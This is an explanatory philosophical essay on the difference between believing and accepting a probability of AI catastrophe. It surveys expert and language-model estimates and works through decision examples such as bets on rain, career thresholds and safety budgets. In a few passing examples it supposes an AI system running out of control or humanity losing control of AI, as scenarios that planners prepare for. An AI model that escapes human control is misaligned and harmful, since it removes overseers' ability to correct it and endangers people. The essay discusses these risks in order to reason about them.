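# Accepting a working probability of AI catastrophe versus believing it

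## Belief, credence and acceptance, and the numbers given for AI catastrophe

People who discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence often give a probability of AI catastrophe, by which they usually mean something like human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss, caused by AI. The number is very often 10%. Some of them believe it. Others accept it in the philosophical sense, which means they choose to take it as given when reasoning for some purpose, whether or not they think it is true. Philosophers developed this distinction in the 1980s and early 1990s, using examples about lawyers and building costs.

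Three people might each write down "10%" for the chance of an AI catastrophe. A safety researcher gives it to a journalist as her estimate. (The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has a real example in Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.) An analyst enters it in a cost-benefit model of a proposed law because the model requires a value for that probability. A manager at an AI company has to set the security budget, and she does so as if the chance were 10%.

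Each of them would give a different reason for choosing 10%. The researcher would point to how capable AI systems are becoming and how well anyone can control them, and if her arguments turn out to be bad, she ought to change her number. The analyst may say that the model needs some figure and that his readers will recognise this one. The manager may say that preparing too little would cost the company far more than preparing too much. The analyst's and manager's reasons are not evidence that the chance is 10%, but they have not made a mistake by using the figure for those reasons.

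The researcher's 10% is a credence. To believe something is to take it to be true in response to evidence. Because evidence is often incomplete, belief comes in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of 50% that it will land heads. Someone with a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe thinks that it probably will not happen. People who state such a figure for AI often call it their p(doom), which Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of September 2026, explains as short for "probability of doom". The label doesn't show how the speaker is using the figure. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

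The analyst and the manager have accepted 10%. Philosophers mostly write about accepting plain propositions, such as that a client is innocent. These cases show what acceptance is, though accepting a probability raises some further questions.

### Bratman's four contrasts

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people reason and act on things they accept for the occasion as well as on what they believe, and that practical pressures can make this reasonable. His account adds acceptance to the familiar picture in which people act to get what they want in light of what they believe.

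Bratman's argument, in the version reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (1999), begins with planning. People have limited resources for thinking and need to coordinate with one another and with themselves over time, so they settle on partial plans early and fill them in later. An existing plan determines which problem to solve next (someone who has decided to build a house has to find the money) and rules out options that conflict with the rest of the plan or with the person's beliefs.

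Bratman calls whatever a person takes for granted while deliberating her cognitive background. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, explains that this background consists by default of her beliefs and credences. In some contexts, though, she adjusts it, either by leaving out something she believes or by adding, and so accepting, something she doesn't believe.

Bratman's builder does this. Several subcontractors have each given him a price range, and when planning he takes for granted that every job will cost the top of its range. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five subcontractors each quote between £20,000 and £30,000, that every price within a range is equally likely, and that the five prices are independent. The builder plans on £150,000. The expected bill is £125,000, and the chance that the actual bill will come within £5,000 of his planning figure is 1 in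 3,840. He would be foolish to bet on £150,000, but he may still be right to plan on it if running out of money before the roof is finished would be much worse than having some left over.

Bratman names four features of belief and contrasts acceptance with belief on each.

**Context.** A person's beliefs do not depend on context, but what they accept reasonably can. The builder who thinks the bill will be about £125,000 can accept £150,000 when he asks whether he can afford to start, and something nearer the middle when a neighbour wants to know what such a house costs. His belief about the bill stays the same. The researcher's credence should likewise be the same whether she is talking to a journalist or thinking about her pension. The manager settled on her 10% for the security budget and need not use it in the company's sales forecast.

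**Truth.** Belief aims at truth, while acceptance can respond to practical considerations that are not evidence of truth. How badly the builder would suffer from a shortfall doesn't affect what the plasterer will charge, but it matters a great deal to which figure the builder should plan on. Similarly, Bratman and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen both allow that a person might accept a close friend's claim because of the friendship, even though the evidence, including the friend's own word, doesn't favour believing it. This is the contrast people most easily forget when they talk about AI. A catastrophe would be terrible, which is an excellent reason to prepare for one but no reason to think it more likely.

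Belief is not normally under direct voluntary control. If someone offered the researcher a large sum to have a credence of 20% by this evening, she could say "20%", but she couldn't make herself believe it just for the money. She could read more and see whether her credence changed. The analyst can change his working probability from 10% to 20% by typing in a cell, whether his reason is good or bad.

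**Fit.** Beliefs are subject to what Bratman calls an ideal of agglomeration, meaning that a person should be able to combine all of them into one consistent picture. If a researcher's credence in extinction within ten years is 10%, her credence in extinction within a hundred years can't be 5%, because the hundred years include the ten. If she has stated both, even on different days to different people, she has to give one up. The ideal doesn't apply in the same way to acceptances across contexts, so an analyst can run his model at 10% for one client and 5% for another without having to revise either figure. Within a single context, acceptances still have to be consistent. A builder would be confused if he applied for a loan based on one total and worked out the repayments from another.

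The contrasts between belief and acceptance are loose. Bratman claims that acceptance *can* vary with context and *can* respond to practical pressure. This allows for people accepting what they already believe, and they usually do, since beliefs are the default background for reasoning. The researcher might plan her own career around the 10% she believes, and the figure would then be both her credence and her working probability, meaning a probability she accepts and reasons with in a particular context. To tell whether the figure is a credence, a working probability or both, one would have to know what would make her change it.

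### Premises, policies and useful falsehoods

Cohen had drawn a similar distinction in 1989, three years before Bratman's essay. On his account, to accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in reasoning. A person can adopt a policy for a reason, stick to it when it becomes uncomfortable, and drop it when the job is over. Cohen's example is a defence lawyer who does not believe that his client is innocent but accepts it for professional purposes. The lawyer builds the case from that premise, looking for the witness who ought to exist if the client was elsewhere that night, but he need not rely on it outside his work.

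The builder chooses his own premise to protect his own money, whereas the lawyer's premise comes with the job, and another lawyer with the same client would reason from the same one. An analyst whose client has told him to assume a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is in the lawyer's position. His figure doesn't show what he thinks, and neither does his report, however confidently he writes it.

Robert Stalnaker argued in 1984 that it can be reasonable to accept something known to be false. Doing so can make an inquiry simpler, or make it possible at all, and sometimes the inquirer knows that the difference between the falsehood and the truth won't significantly affect the answer to the question at hand. This reasoning applies to much of science, and Newton's laws are the standard example. The evidence for relativity counts against them, but anyone working out where a ball will land is right to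 use them. They are acceptable only for some questions, though, since the clocks on navigation satellites have to allow for relativity.

Stalnaker's condition justifies less in the case of AI catastrophe than people might hope. Someone whose credence is 9% can usually work with 10%, because few conclusions will depend on the difference, but someone whose credence is 0.1% can defend 10% as a simplification only if he knows that both numbers would give the same answer to his question. He may have some other reason for accepting 10%, as the lawyer did, but then he has to explain what it is.

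Lennertz adds cases in which people accept something they aren't sure of. A game show contestant half remembers that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and gives that answer because she has to say something. In another case, two people are hunting for keys, and one refuses to go on until the other grants that the keys might be in the office. The other is fairly sure he has already looked there, but he grants it and they search the office again. These cases are closer to the situation of most people who need a number for AI catastrophe. They settle on a number more because they can't proceed without one than because it is a convenient falsehood.

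Bratman writes that acceptance can't "be identified with mere supposition or mere pretence". A student who supposes that the square root of two is a fraction, in order to derive a contradiction, has no intention of relying on it. Unlike imagination, acceptance brings with it a willingness to reason, decide and act as if the thing were true. This is also why acceptance has limits even though it is partly voluntary. Lennertz points out that he can imagine that gravity doesn't apply to him, but that in most circumstances he can't accept it, since he seems unable to make decisions on that basis.

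A fairly good way to tell acceptance from supposition in claims about AI is to check whether the assumption affects the person's plans. Officials who spend an afternoon on an exercise about a runaway AI system have supposed a catastrophe. The manager who moves money because of her 10% figure has accepted a probability. Someone who says he is "assuming 10%" but would make the same plans without that assumption has at most supposed it.

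### How far the stated figures spread

The distinction matters in practice because people who have studied the matter believe very different figures. If they roughly agreed, planners could simply use the shared figure. The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the last of these, whose results came out only in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, got replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. It asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three versions of the question, 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance. In the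 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers on an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. In September 2026 the institute began putting similar questions to language models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading models. Each model searches the web and reads sources before it produces a probability, and the institute plans to rerun the forecast every week (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together people who disagreed sharply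 about the danger, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts over three rounds of questions in late 2025.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
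| Forecasting Research Institute | The same panel, if AI progress is slow | As above | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | As above | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AIRO's four language models, 10 September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Medians 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
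| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | "Concerned" and "skeptic" groups, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% and 0.12% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

In this table, 10% is the chance of permanent disempowerment or worse at any time, the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity this century if progress is rapid, and the minimum chance of a million deaths within five years. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore be estimating different things. Wording accounts for only part of the spread, however. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration considered the same event and the same deadline, and their figures still differed by a factor of more than 160. A similar but narrower gap had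 appeared a year earlier in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives its median estimates for human extinction from any cause by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range predictions. For extinction caused by AI, the tournament's medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

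Some individual researchers give estimates higher than any of the medians. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for extinction, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These look like credences in the ordinary sense, reports of what each researcher thinks.

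The collective figures are harder to classify. On the day AIRO forecast 6%, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050, and within two weeks Harford was reporting a figure under 5%, a change that the weekly reruns could explain. A reader may come to believe the 6% after looking into the matter, but the institute's publishing it does not make it anyone's credence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even the AI researchers' median is the middle of a wide range of answers, and many of the respondents think the true figure is far higher or far lower. An analyst who copies their 10% median into a model is choosing one number from many answers rather than adopting a belief the researchers share, and needs a reason for that choice.

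## What it is to accept a probability

The lawyer accepts that his client is innocent, and the builder accepts that the house will cost £150,000. An analyst who types 10% into a model accepts a figure for how likely a catastrophe is, not that one will or won't happen. A probability is a stranger thing to take as given. Philosophers came to the question of what it is to accept one through a puzzle about people whose evidence is too thin to support any exact credence.

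### Two bets on rain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga imagined a stranger in the street pulling three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Neither 18% nor 54% seems the right probability for an onlooker to give to the next object being toothpaste too. More computing power wouldn't help, because the problem is with the evidence. Many philosophers conclude that the onlooker should have an imprecise credence, covering a range such as 10 to 80%. Elga's more realistic examples include a nuclear attack on an American city this century, and AI catastrophe would be a natural addition.

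The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses a committee to illustrate an imprecise credence. Each member has an exact credence somewhere in the range, and the person holds whatever opinions all the members share. If they all think rain is more likely than snow, so does she, but if they disagree, she has no settled view about which is more likely.

Elga objects that such a person can't know what to do. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 10 to 80%, and someone tells her he will offer her two bets, one right after the other. On Bet A she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. On Bet B she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of rain, the average gain from Bet A is 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. The average gain from Bet B is 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive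 when *p* is above 40%.

| Probability of rain | Average gain from Bet A | Average gain from Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 |

Every exact probability is below 60% or above 40%, so someone with an exact credence always has reason to take at least one of the bets. Anyone who takes both wins $5 whatever the weather. But the committee is split on each bet. If she may do as she likes when it is split, she may refuse Bet A because rain could be 80% likely, and a minute later refuse Bet B because rain could be 10% likely. She would then miss a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who knew that both bets were coming would do this.

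He then looks for a rule that would stop her. One rule is to always use the middle of her range, 45%. But then a ticket worth $100 if the next object is toothpaste would be worth exactly $45 to an onlooker with the same range, and it would be odd if evidence too vague to determine an exact credence could determine an exact price. Another rule is that acting narrows a person's credence, so that refusing Bet A leaves her with a range of 60 to 80%. Elga replies that someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would then become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, without learning anything about the weather. After rejecting some further rules, he concludes that a perfectly rational person has only exact credences.

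The philosopher Isaac Levi, however, thought it could be reasonable to refuse both bets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make sensible sequences of choices. Planners don't have to wait for this dispute to be settled. Many people can say only that the chance of AI catastrophe is somewhere between 1 and 20%, whether or not a perfectly rational being would have a more precise estimate, and some of them have to set budgets.

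### Identifying with a credence

Sarah Moss proposed a different solution in 2015, which Lennertz develops. On her view, someone with an imprecise credence acts on the one exact credence within the range that the person "identifies with" at the time, and no formula determines which one that is.

Moss's example is a woman whose elderly mother must move in either with her or with her sister in a distant city. The woman can't tell where her mother would be happier, but after agonising she settles on her own home. She therefore refuses to trade five local bus tickets, which her mother would use, for a friend's 5,000 air miles. The next morning, with no new evidence, she leans towards her sister's home instead. Another friend offers her six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and she refuses because she'll now need the miles for visits. If she had made both trades, she would be one bus ticket better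 off. Moss thinks she has done nothing irrational, since people do change their minds about hard questions. In Elga's case the bets come so close together that a real change of mind is unlikely, and refusing both would usually be a mistake.

Moss didn't say what it is to identify with a credence. Lennertz argues that it is to accept that the probability is a certain number. People identify with many things, such as an Italian heritage or a city's housing policy, and what they identify with affects how they act, is partly under their control, and can change with the setting. Moss also needs a person to be able to switch from one credence to another for practical reasons, without new evidence and without making the two consistent. Bratman distinguished acceptance from belief by nearly the same features. Acceptance also fits because its purpose is to supply what a person takes for granted while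 deciding.

If Lennertz is right, people with imprecise credences need no special decision rule. They can follow the general rule that it is permissible to act in accordance with what one rationally accepts and impermissible to act otherwise. Once the woman in Elga's example has accepted 70% for rain, she can calculate in the ordinary way that she should refuse Bet A and take Bet B, even though her credence in rain is still 10 to 80%. This also deals with the poncho case. Elga was right that choosing a coat is no reason to change one's opinion about the weather, but the choice may well come with a change in what one takes as given for the afternoon.

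Elga's Sally is a harder case for Lennertz. She cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. Suppose she refuses Bet A because she has accepted 70%. She should then take Bet B. If someone had offered her only Bet B, she could have accepted 20% and refused it. Yet Bet B would pay her the same in both situations, so it is hard to see why she should be free to refuse it in one and not the other. Elga used the case to argue against a rule that people should stick to their plans, but it seems to count equally against a duty to stick to an accepted number. Lennertz can answer that what it is rational to do depends on what a person accepts as well as on the payoffs, and that someone who kept changing her premises would be too divided to deliberate at all. That is a good answer for people and organisations, which have limited time and have to coordinate. It may not persuade Elga,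 whose Sally can change her mind without loss or discomfort.

James Joyce described something similar in 2010 under the name "pragmatic sharpening". A person sharpens when she makes a choice as if her credal state were only part of what it really is. Joyce's version doesn't require a single number. Someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is 1 to 20% might sharpen it to 5 to 15% for one decision and to exactly 10% for another.

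One could also model this by letting a person deliberately shift her credences from one context to the next, so that she accepts different things in each. These shifts may eventually change her beliefs, but only as a side effect of many adjustments to what she accepts. The drawback is that "credence" then covers something she can change at will.

### What the analyst accepts

"Accepting that the probability is 10%" could mean several things, and Lennertz is content with any of three.

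Accepting a probability could mean accepting a proposition about probability, as the lawyer accepts a proposition about his client. Many philosophers doubt that there are propositions of this kind. "The probability of heads is 50%" might describe how often a coin lands heads, but nobody has a record of past civilisations in which to count AI catastrophes. Perhaps the proposition is about what the evidence supports. The standard objection is that someone may know that her evidence supports one of two figures, but not which, and settle on a credence halfway between. She doesn't believe that the evidence supports the halfway figure, so her credence can't be a belief that it does. This is much less of a problem for acceptance, since people can accept what they don't believe.

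Or the analyst might accept the ordinary proposition that there will be an AI catastrophe, but only to degree 10%. Lennertz calls this attitude an "okay", which relates to acceptance as credence relates to belief. Most earlier writers, including Cohen, held that acceptance doesn't come in degrees, because a person either has adopted a policy of using a premise or hasn't. Lennertz replies that they overlooked the difference between plain belief and credence. If someone can take something for granted, she can also take it as likely to some degree and reason as if she had that credence.

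A third possibility, which draws on Moss's later work, is that the analyst accepts an assignment of probabilities, 10% to catastrophe and 90% to no catastrophe, rather than a proposition. On this reading, his acceptance is all or nothing, and the 10% is part of what he accepts.

The analyst's model gives the same result on all three readings, since he multiplies the loss from a catastrophe by 0.1 in each case. Partial acceptance is the easiest to misunderstand, because partly accepting that there will be a catastrophe sounds like being partway to planning for one.

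### Accepting a risk and accepting a disaster

Suppose a woman of thirty can put £1,000 into a pension that will be worth twice as much to her, £2,000, when she retires. In planning her savings, she accepts a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe will prevent her from ever drawing it. The pension's expected value falls to £1,800, so she should still pay in. If she instead plans as though the catastrophe will happen, the pension is worth nothing and she should spend the money now. Her best choice changes only when the probability of catastrophe passes 50%. Someone who says she is working with 10% but stops saving on that ground alone is reasoning from a much higher figure.

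People also make the opposite mistake. Because a 10% chance means that the catastrophe probably won't happen, they plan as though it certainly won't. This does no harm in the pension decision, where 0% and 10% lead to the same choice. But it is a bad way to decide whether to pay for safeguards against AI catastrophe, because all of the safeguards' value comes from the 10% chance that they are ignoring.

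Emergency planning can blur the difference, because planners do reason as if the worst had happened. A team that writes instructions for staff to follow when an AI system gets out of control has to suppose that one has. Even if the team puts the probability at only 10%, the instructions have to cover a full shutdown. But they apply only if the event occurs, and the company still needs a probability to decide how much to spend on the team.

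### How far the figure can stray from the credence

Lennertz holds that accepting a probability outside the range of one's credence is usually irrational. Someone whose credence in rain is 10 to 80% shouldn't plan on a 1% chance, because she thinks rain is more likely than that. By the same rule, someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is 1 to 20% can accept 2%, 10% or 20%, but would need a special reason to accept 40%. The rule allows caution like that of Bratman's builder, who planned on the top of every price range but no higher.

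The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, and one of Lennertz's is the hunt for the keys with numbers added. The reluctant searcher's credence that the keys are in the office is 1 to 5%, but his partner insists on 25%. If he needs his partner's help, it makes sense for him to accept the 25%, even though he may then search the office for longer than he thinks it deserves. A charity would be in much the same position if it applied for money from a department that tells every applicant to assume a 25% chance of AI catastrophe.

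Rounding is another exception. Suppose complicated weather models give someone a credence of 51.073 to 54.924% that it will rain. If she only needs to decide whether to carry a heavy umbrella on a long hike, she can accept 50%. That is just outside the range, but it is easier to work with and won't significantly affect her decision.

The remaining exception is the most useful one for AI. Suppose someone's evidence makes it either 1% or 99% likely that her team won last night, and she can't work out which. She will get $100 for guessing the result correctly, and she can pay $20 to phone a friend who knows it. If she accepts 99%, guessing immediately is worth $99 on average and phoning is worth $80. The same is true at 1%. Yet phoning seems sensible. Lennertz suggests that she accept 50%, which makes a guess worth $50 and phoning the better choice, although she doesn't think her evidence supports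 50%. An analyst who thought that either the concerned group (20%) or the sceptical group (0.12%) in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk must be about right, but had no idea which, might accept 10% for similar reasons, although neither group gave that answer.

The rule about ranges only weakly constrains anyone who is very unsure. If a person's credence runs from 0.1 to 50%, she can accept almost any figure that people seriously propose. Many people have no numerical range and think only that a catastrophe is unlikely but possible. For these cases Lennertz suggests a looser version. If someone is "pretty confident" of something, it would make sense for her to accept 65% and would often be irrational to accept 2%. Likewise, 10% seems a fair working probability for someone who calls AI catastrophe unlikely, but 70% does not.

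### Changing the figure

Moss thinks that people mostly can't switch quickly between the credences they identify with. Lennertz suspects that they can, but says that it is irrational to keep doing so within one inquiry, because it defeats the purpose of accepting anything. For him, whether switching is rational depends on the context, not on how much time has passed. A student can accept Newton's laws in her mechanics class at noon and Einstein's in her cosmology class at one, every day, but she can't reasonably move back and forth between them while solving a single problem.

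This raises the question of when one context ends and another begins. Seamus Bradley, Steele's co-author, raised it as an objection to Moss in 2019, using a variation on a case of Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn contains thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing blue, a person may well choose red, since she knows how many red marbles there are. Given a choice between a prize for drawing a marble that isn't blue and one for drawing a marble that isn't red, she may prefer "not red", because she knows that sixty marbles qualify. Her first choice makes sense only if the probability of blue is below a third, and her second only if it is above a third. If she can switch between the two probabilities in a few seconds, it is not obvious why Elga's bettor can't do the same and refuse both bets.

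Lennertz answers that Ellsberg's two choices are different inquiries, even when one directly follows the other. The same dislike of unknown odds leads the chooser to assume few blue marbles in the first and many in the second. Bets A and B are of the same kind, and nothing comparable justifies changing the probability between them. The appeal to different inquiries seems the weakest part of his account, since anyone who wants to use a new number can claim to be asking a new question. But it does suggest checking whether one steady attitude explains both figures. A company might use 1% for AI catastrophe when it decides whether to delay a product and 10% when it applies for public money for safety research. The only attitude that explains both may be a wish to use whichever probability suits it.

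### Telling a working 10% from a credence of 10%

The manager who is setting a security budget might have a credence in AI catastrophe that ranges from 1 to 20%. She is considering a safeguard that, on some scale of value, costs 5 points and would be worth 100 if there would otherwise be a catastrophe. At 1% the safeguard loses 4 points on average, and at 20% it gains 15, so her credence doesn't settle whether to approve it. She accepts 10%, at which it gains 5 points, and approves it. A colleague whose credence is exactly 10% does the same calculation and also approves it.

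Moss was unimpressed by the suggestion that people like the manager have an exact credence that changes from time to time. She called the difference between a credence someone "has" and one she "identifies with" a "distinction without a difference". Lennertz thinks there is a difference and that Moss should say so too. When the manager turns to another decision and accepts another figure, her credence stays at 1 to 20%. Someone who thinks a credence is just a pattern of action will have trouble seeing this, because the two colleagues act identically in the budget meeting.

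New evidence can affect the colleague's credence and the manager's working figure differently. Suppose both people learn something that is twice as likely to be true if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The colleague's credence should rise from 10% to about 18%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard approach for the manager is to update every probability in her range separately, which changes the range to roughly 2 to 33%. Her working figure of 10% is still well inside it, so she can reasonably leave the budget alone until its next review. If the evidence were instead ten times as likely when no catastrophe is coming as when one is, the colleague's credence would fall to about 1%, and the manager's range to between 0.1 and 2.4%. Her 10% would then be outside the range, and she would have to replace it or find a special reason for keeping it.

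Something other than the evidence can also change. If the board asks for next year's budget on the assumption of 5%, the manager can adopt that figure without changing her opinion. The colleague can adopt it too, since having an exact credence doesn't prevent anyone from accepting a different number. But if someone asks him how likely he really thinks a catastrophe is, he should still answer 10%, whereas the manager should give a range.

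Their behaviour away from the office may be more revealing. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Laura Soter describes a person who accepts something as keeping her belief but preventing it from having its usual effects on her reasoning and behaviour, and reasoning from something else instead. Soter compares this to regulating emotions, as when someone feels angry but doesn't let the anger guide what she does. If this is right, the manager should rarely use her 10% outside the decisions for which she adopted it. When she thinks about her pension, or a friend asks whether she is worried about AI, she should fall back on her vaguer opinion, while the colleague will go on thinking in terms of 10% unless he has some reason not to.

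None of these tests is conclusive on its own. People neglect evidence that ought to change their credences, and a cautious person may give a range in conversation when she has a number in mind. The tests also work badly on a manager who uses 10% for everything, at work and at home, year after year. She might still act differently from her colleague if the evidence shifted or the board asked for another figure. If she would act the same as her colleague even then, it is hard to see what would make her credence 1 to 20% rather than 10%.

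## Deciding whether a plan needs a working probability

The manager with a credence of 1 to 20% had to accept some figure because her safeguard was worth buying at 20% but not at 1%. Many decisions don't require a single figure. Lennertz describes someone who is wearing a $3,000 suede coat and whose credence in rain is 10 to 80%. She should take an umbrella at every figure in that range, so she can leave her credence vague. Anyone planning around AI catastrophe should check whether the same choice is best across their whole range before they look for a number.

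### Finding the decision threshold

Suppose a graduate has two job offers. An ordinary job is worth 1 unit for certain on her scale for comparing careers. A job in AI safety is worth 20 units if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the safety job is worth 20*p* on average, and the two jobs are equally good when *p* is 1/20, or 5%. That is her decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice switches.

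If her credence is 8 to 40%, the safety job is worth between 1.6 and 8 units, so it beats the ordinary job across the whole range and she can take it without a working probability. If her credence is 1 to 20%, the safety job is worth between 0.2 and 4 units, and she can't choose until she narrows the range or finds another way to decide. The first range is wider but easier to act on, because all of it is above 5%.

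In *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)*, a doctoral researcher recommends finding the thresholds first, then the plausible range, and only then deciding whether to analyse the probability further. If the thresholds are 10% and 90% and every plausible estimate falls between them, the analysis is finished. The researcher admits that finding the thresholds is the harder part. One person may also face different thresholds for different decisions. A legislator whose credence is 8 to 40% might find that safety research is worth funding at every figure in her range, but that delaying new AI systems is justified only in the upper half.

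A threshold is only as reliable as the payoffs used to calculate it. If the graduate thinks the safety job could be worth anything from 10 to 100 units when the danger is real, her threshold could be anything from 10% to 1%, and a credence of 8 to 40% no longer settles whether to take it. If the job would be worth 0.6 units even without any danger, because she would learn useful skills, the original threshold falls from 5% to about 2%. She should redo the calculation with the least favourable payoffs she takes seriously.

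In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer put the chance of AI that outperforms very effective people at most economically useful tasks at about 10% within ten years and 50% within fifty, and held these figures "very weakly". Instead of refining them, the writer calculated the value of a safety career under several sets of opinions, to see how far those opinions would have to move before the career stopped looking so good. That happened only if a reader was confident that the field would have plenty of staff, that its work would very probably be useless, and that humanity would very probably die out soon anyway. The writer concluded that reconsidering the choice every few years was enough.

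The writer varied the opinions, but the same mistake affected every result. The post divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers, which gives the average contribution. A commenter pointed out that a newcomer probably adds less than the average, since 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would, and the writer added a correction. The post also compared AI safety with an ordinary career, so it doesn't show that AI safety is better than, say, preventing pandemics.

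### What the figure does in the calculation

In the graduate's calculation, the value of the safety job rises in direct proportion to *p*. This assumes that her work would do equal good in every case where the danger is real. But if a catastrophe is almost certain, one more researcher probably won't be enough to stop it.

Another way to model her work uses log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and about 2.9 at 95%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this scale "stretches out" probabilities near 0 and 1, where small differences can matter a great deal. Suppose a piece of safety work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same small amount wherever they start. The probability then falls by roughly that amount multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). Work that lowers the log-odds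 by 0.1 takes about 2.5 percentage points off a 50% risk and about half a point off a 5% or 95% risk.

Suppose the graduate's job is worth 20*p*(1 − *p*) units instead of 20*p*.

| Probability that the danger is real | Safety job at 20*p* | Safety job at 20*p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.95 |

The new formula changes little for someone with a low credence, but it reverses the choice for someone with a very high one. The ordinary job is now better above about 94.7% as well as below about 5.3%. Two people who agree on the payoffs and both put the danger at 95% could therefore choose different jobs if they disagree about how safety work helps.

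A reasonable argument supports the log-odds version. If researchers have to reach some unknown standard, and our uncertainty about how far short they will fall follows a logistic curve (which looks much like a bell curve), then each equal step forward shifts the log-odds by the same amount. But nobody has measured the effect of safety research this way, and the symmetry between 5% and 95% holds only for small contributions. For example, work that halved the odds would lower 5% to 2.6% and 95% to 90.5%.

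The philosopher David Thorstad reached a related result in *High risk, low reward* (2023), which covers every kind of threat to humanity. His starting model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. Surviving the present century is then worth *v*/*r*, since a lower risk means a longer future. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.1*r*, which is worth 0.1*r* × *v*/*r* = 0.1*v*, so *r* cancels out. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Someone who uses this model to value a project needs to know what fraction of the risk it would remove, but doesn't need a working probability of extinction.

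If the project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, it is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20% as at 0.2%. Pessimists can avoid these results by assuming what Thorstad calls the time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% in every century after this one. Survival is then worth 1,000*v* whatever the present risk, and cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 20*v* at 20% and 2*v* at 2%. Someone who expects people either to lose control of AI this century or to master it for good is assuming something like this, and for them a higher figure does make safety work more valuable. Thorstad thinks the assumption is poorly supported, but whether one makes it can affect the calculation more than the choice between 2% and 20%.

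### Does anyone need to accept a probability?

For someone with an exact credence, a working probability seems redundant if it matches the credence and irrational if it doesn't. An ideal reasoner with the graduate's job offers and a credence of exactly 3% would value the safety job at 0.6 units and take the ordinary one. Accepting 3% would only give her credence another name. If she accepted 10%, she would value the safety job at 2 units and take it, losing 0.4 units by her own credence.

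She can't defend 10% as a way of being cautious, either. Bratman's builder planned on £150,000 because a shortfall would be so bad. An ideal builder would instead consider every possible bill, factor in how bad each shortfall would be, and set aside whatever sum came out best, without taking a false figure as given. The graduate's 20 units already include how bad an AI catastrophe would be, so raising the probability for the same reason would count it twice.

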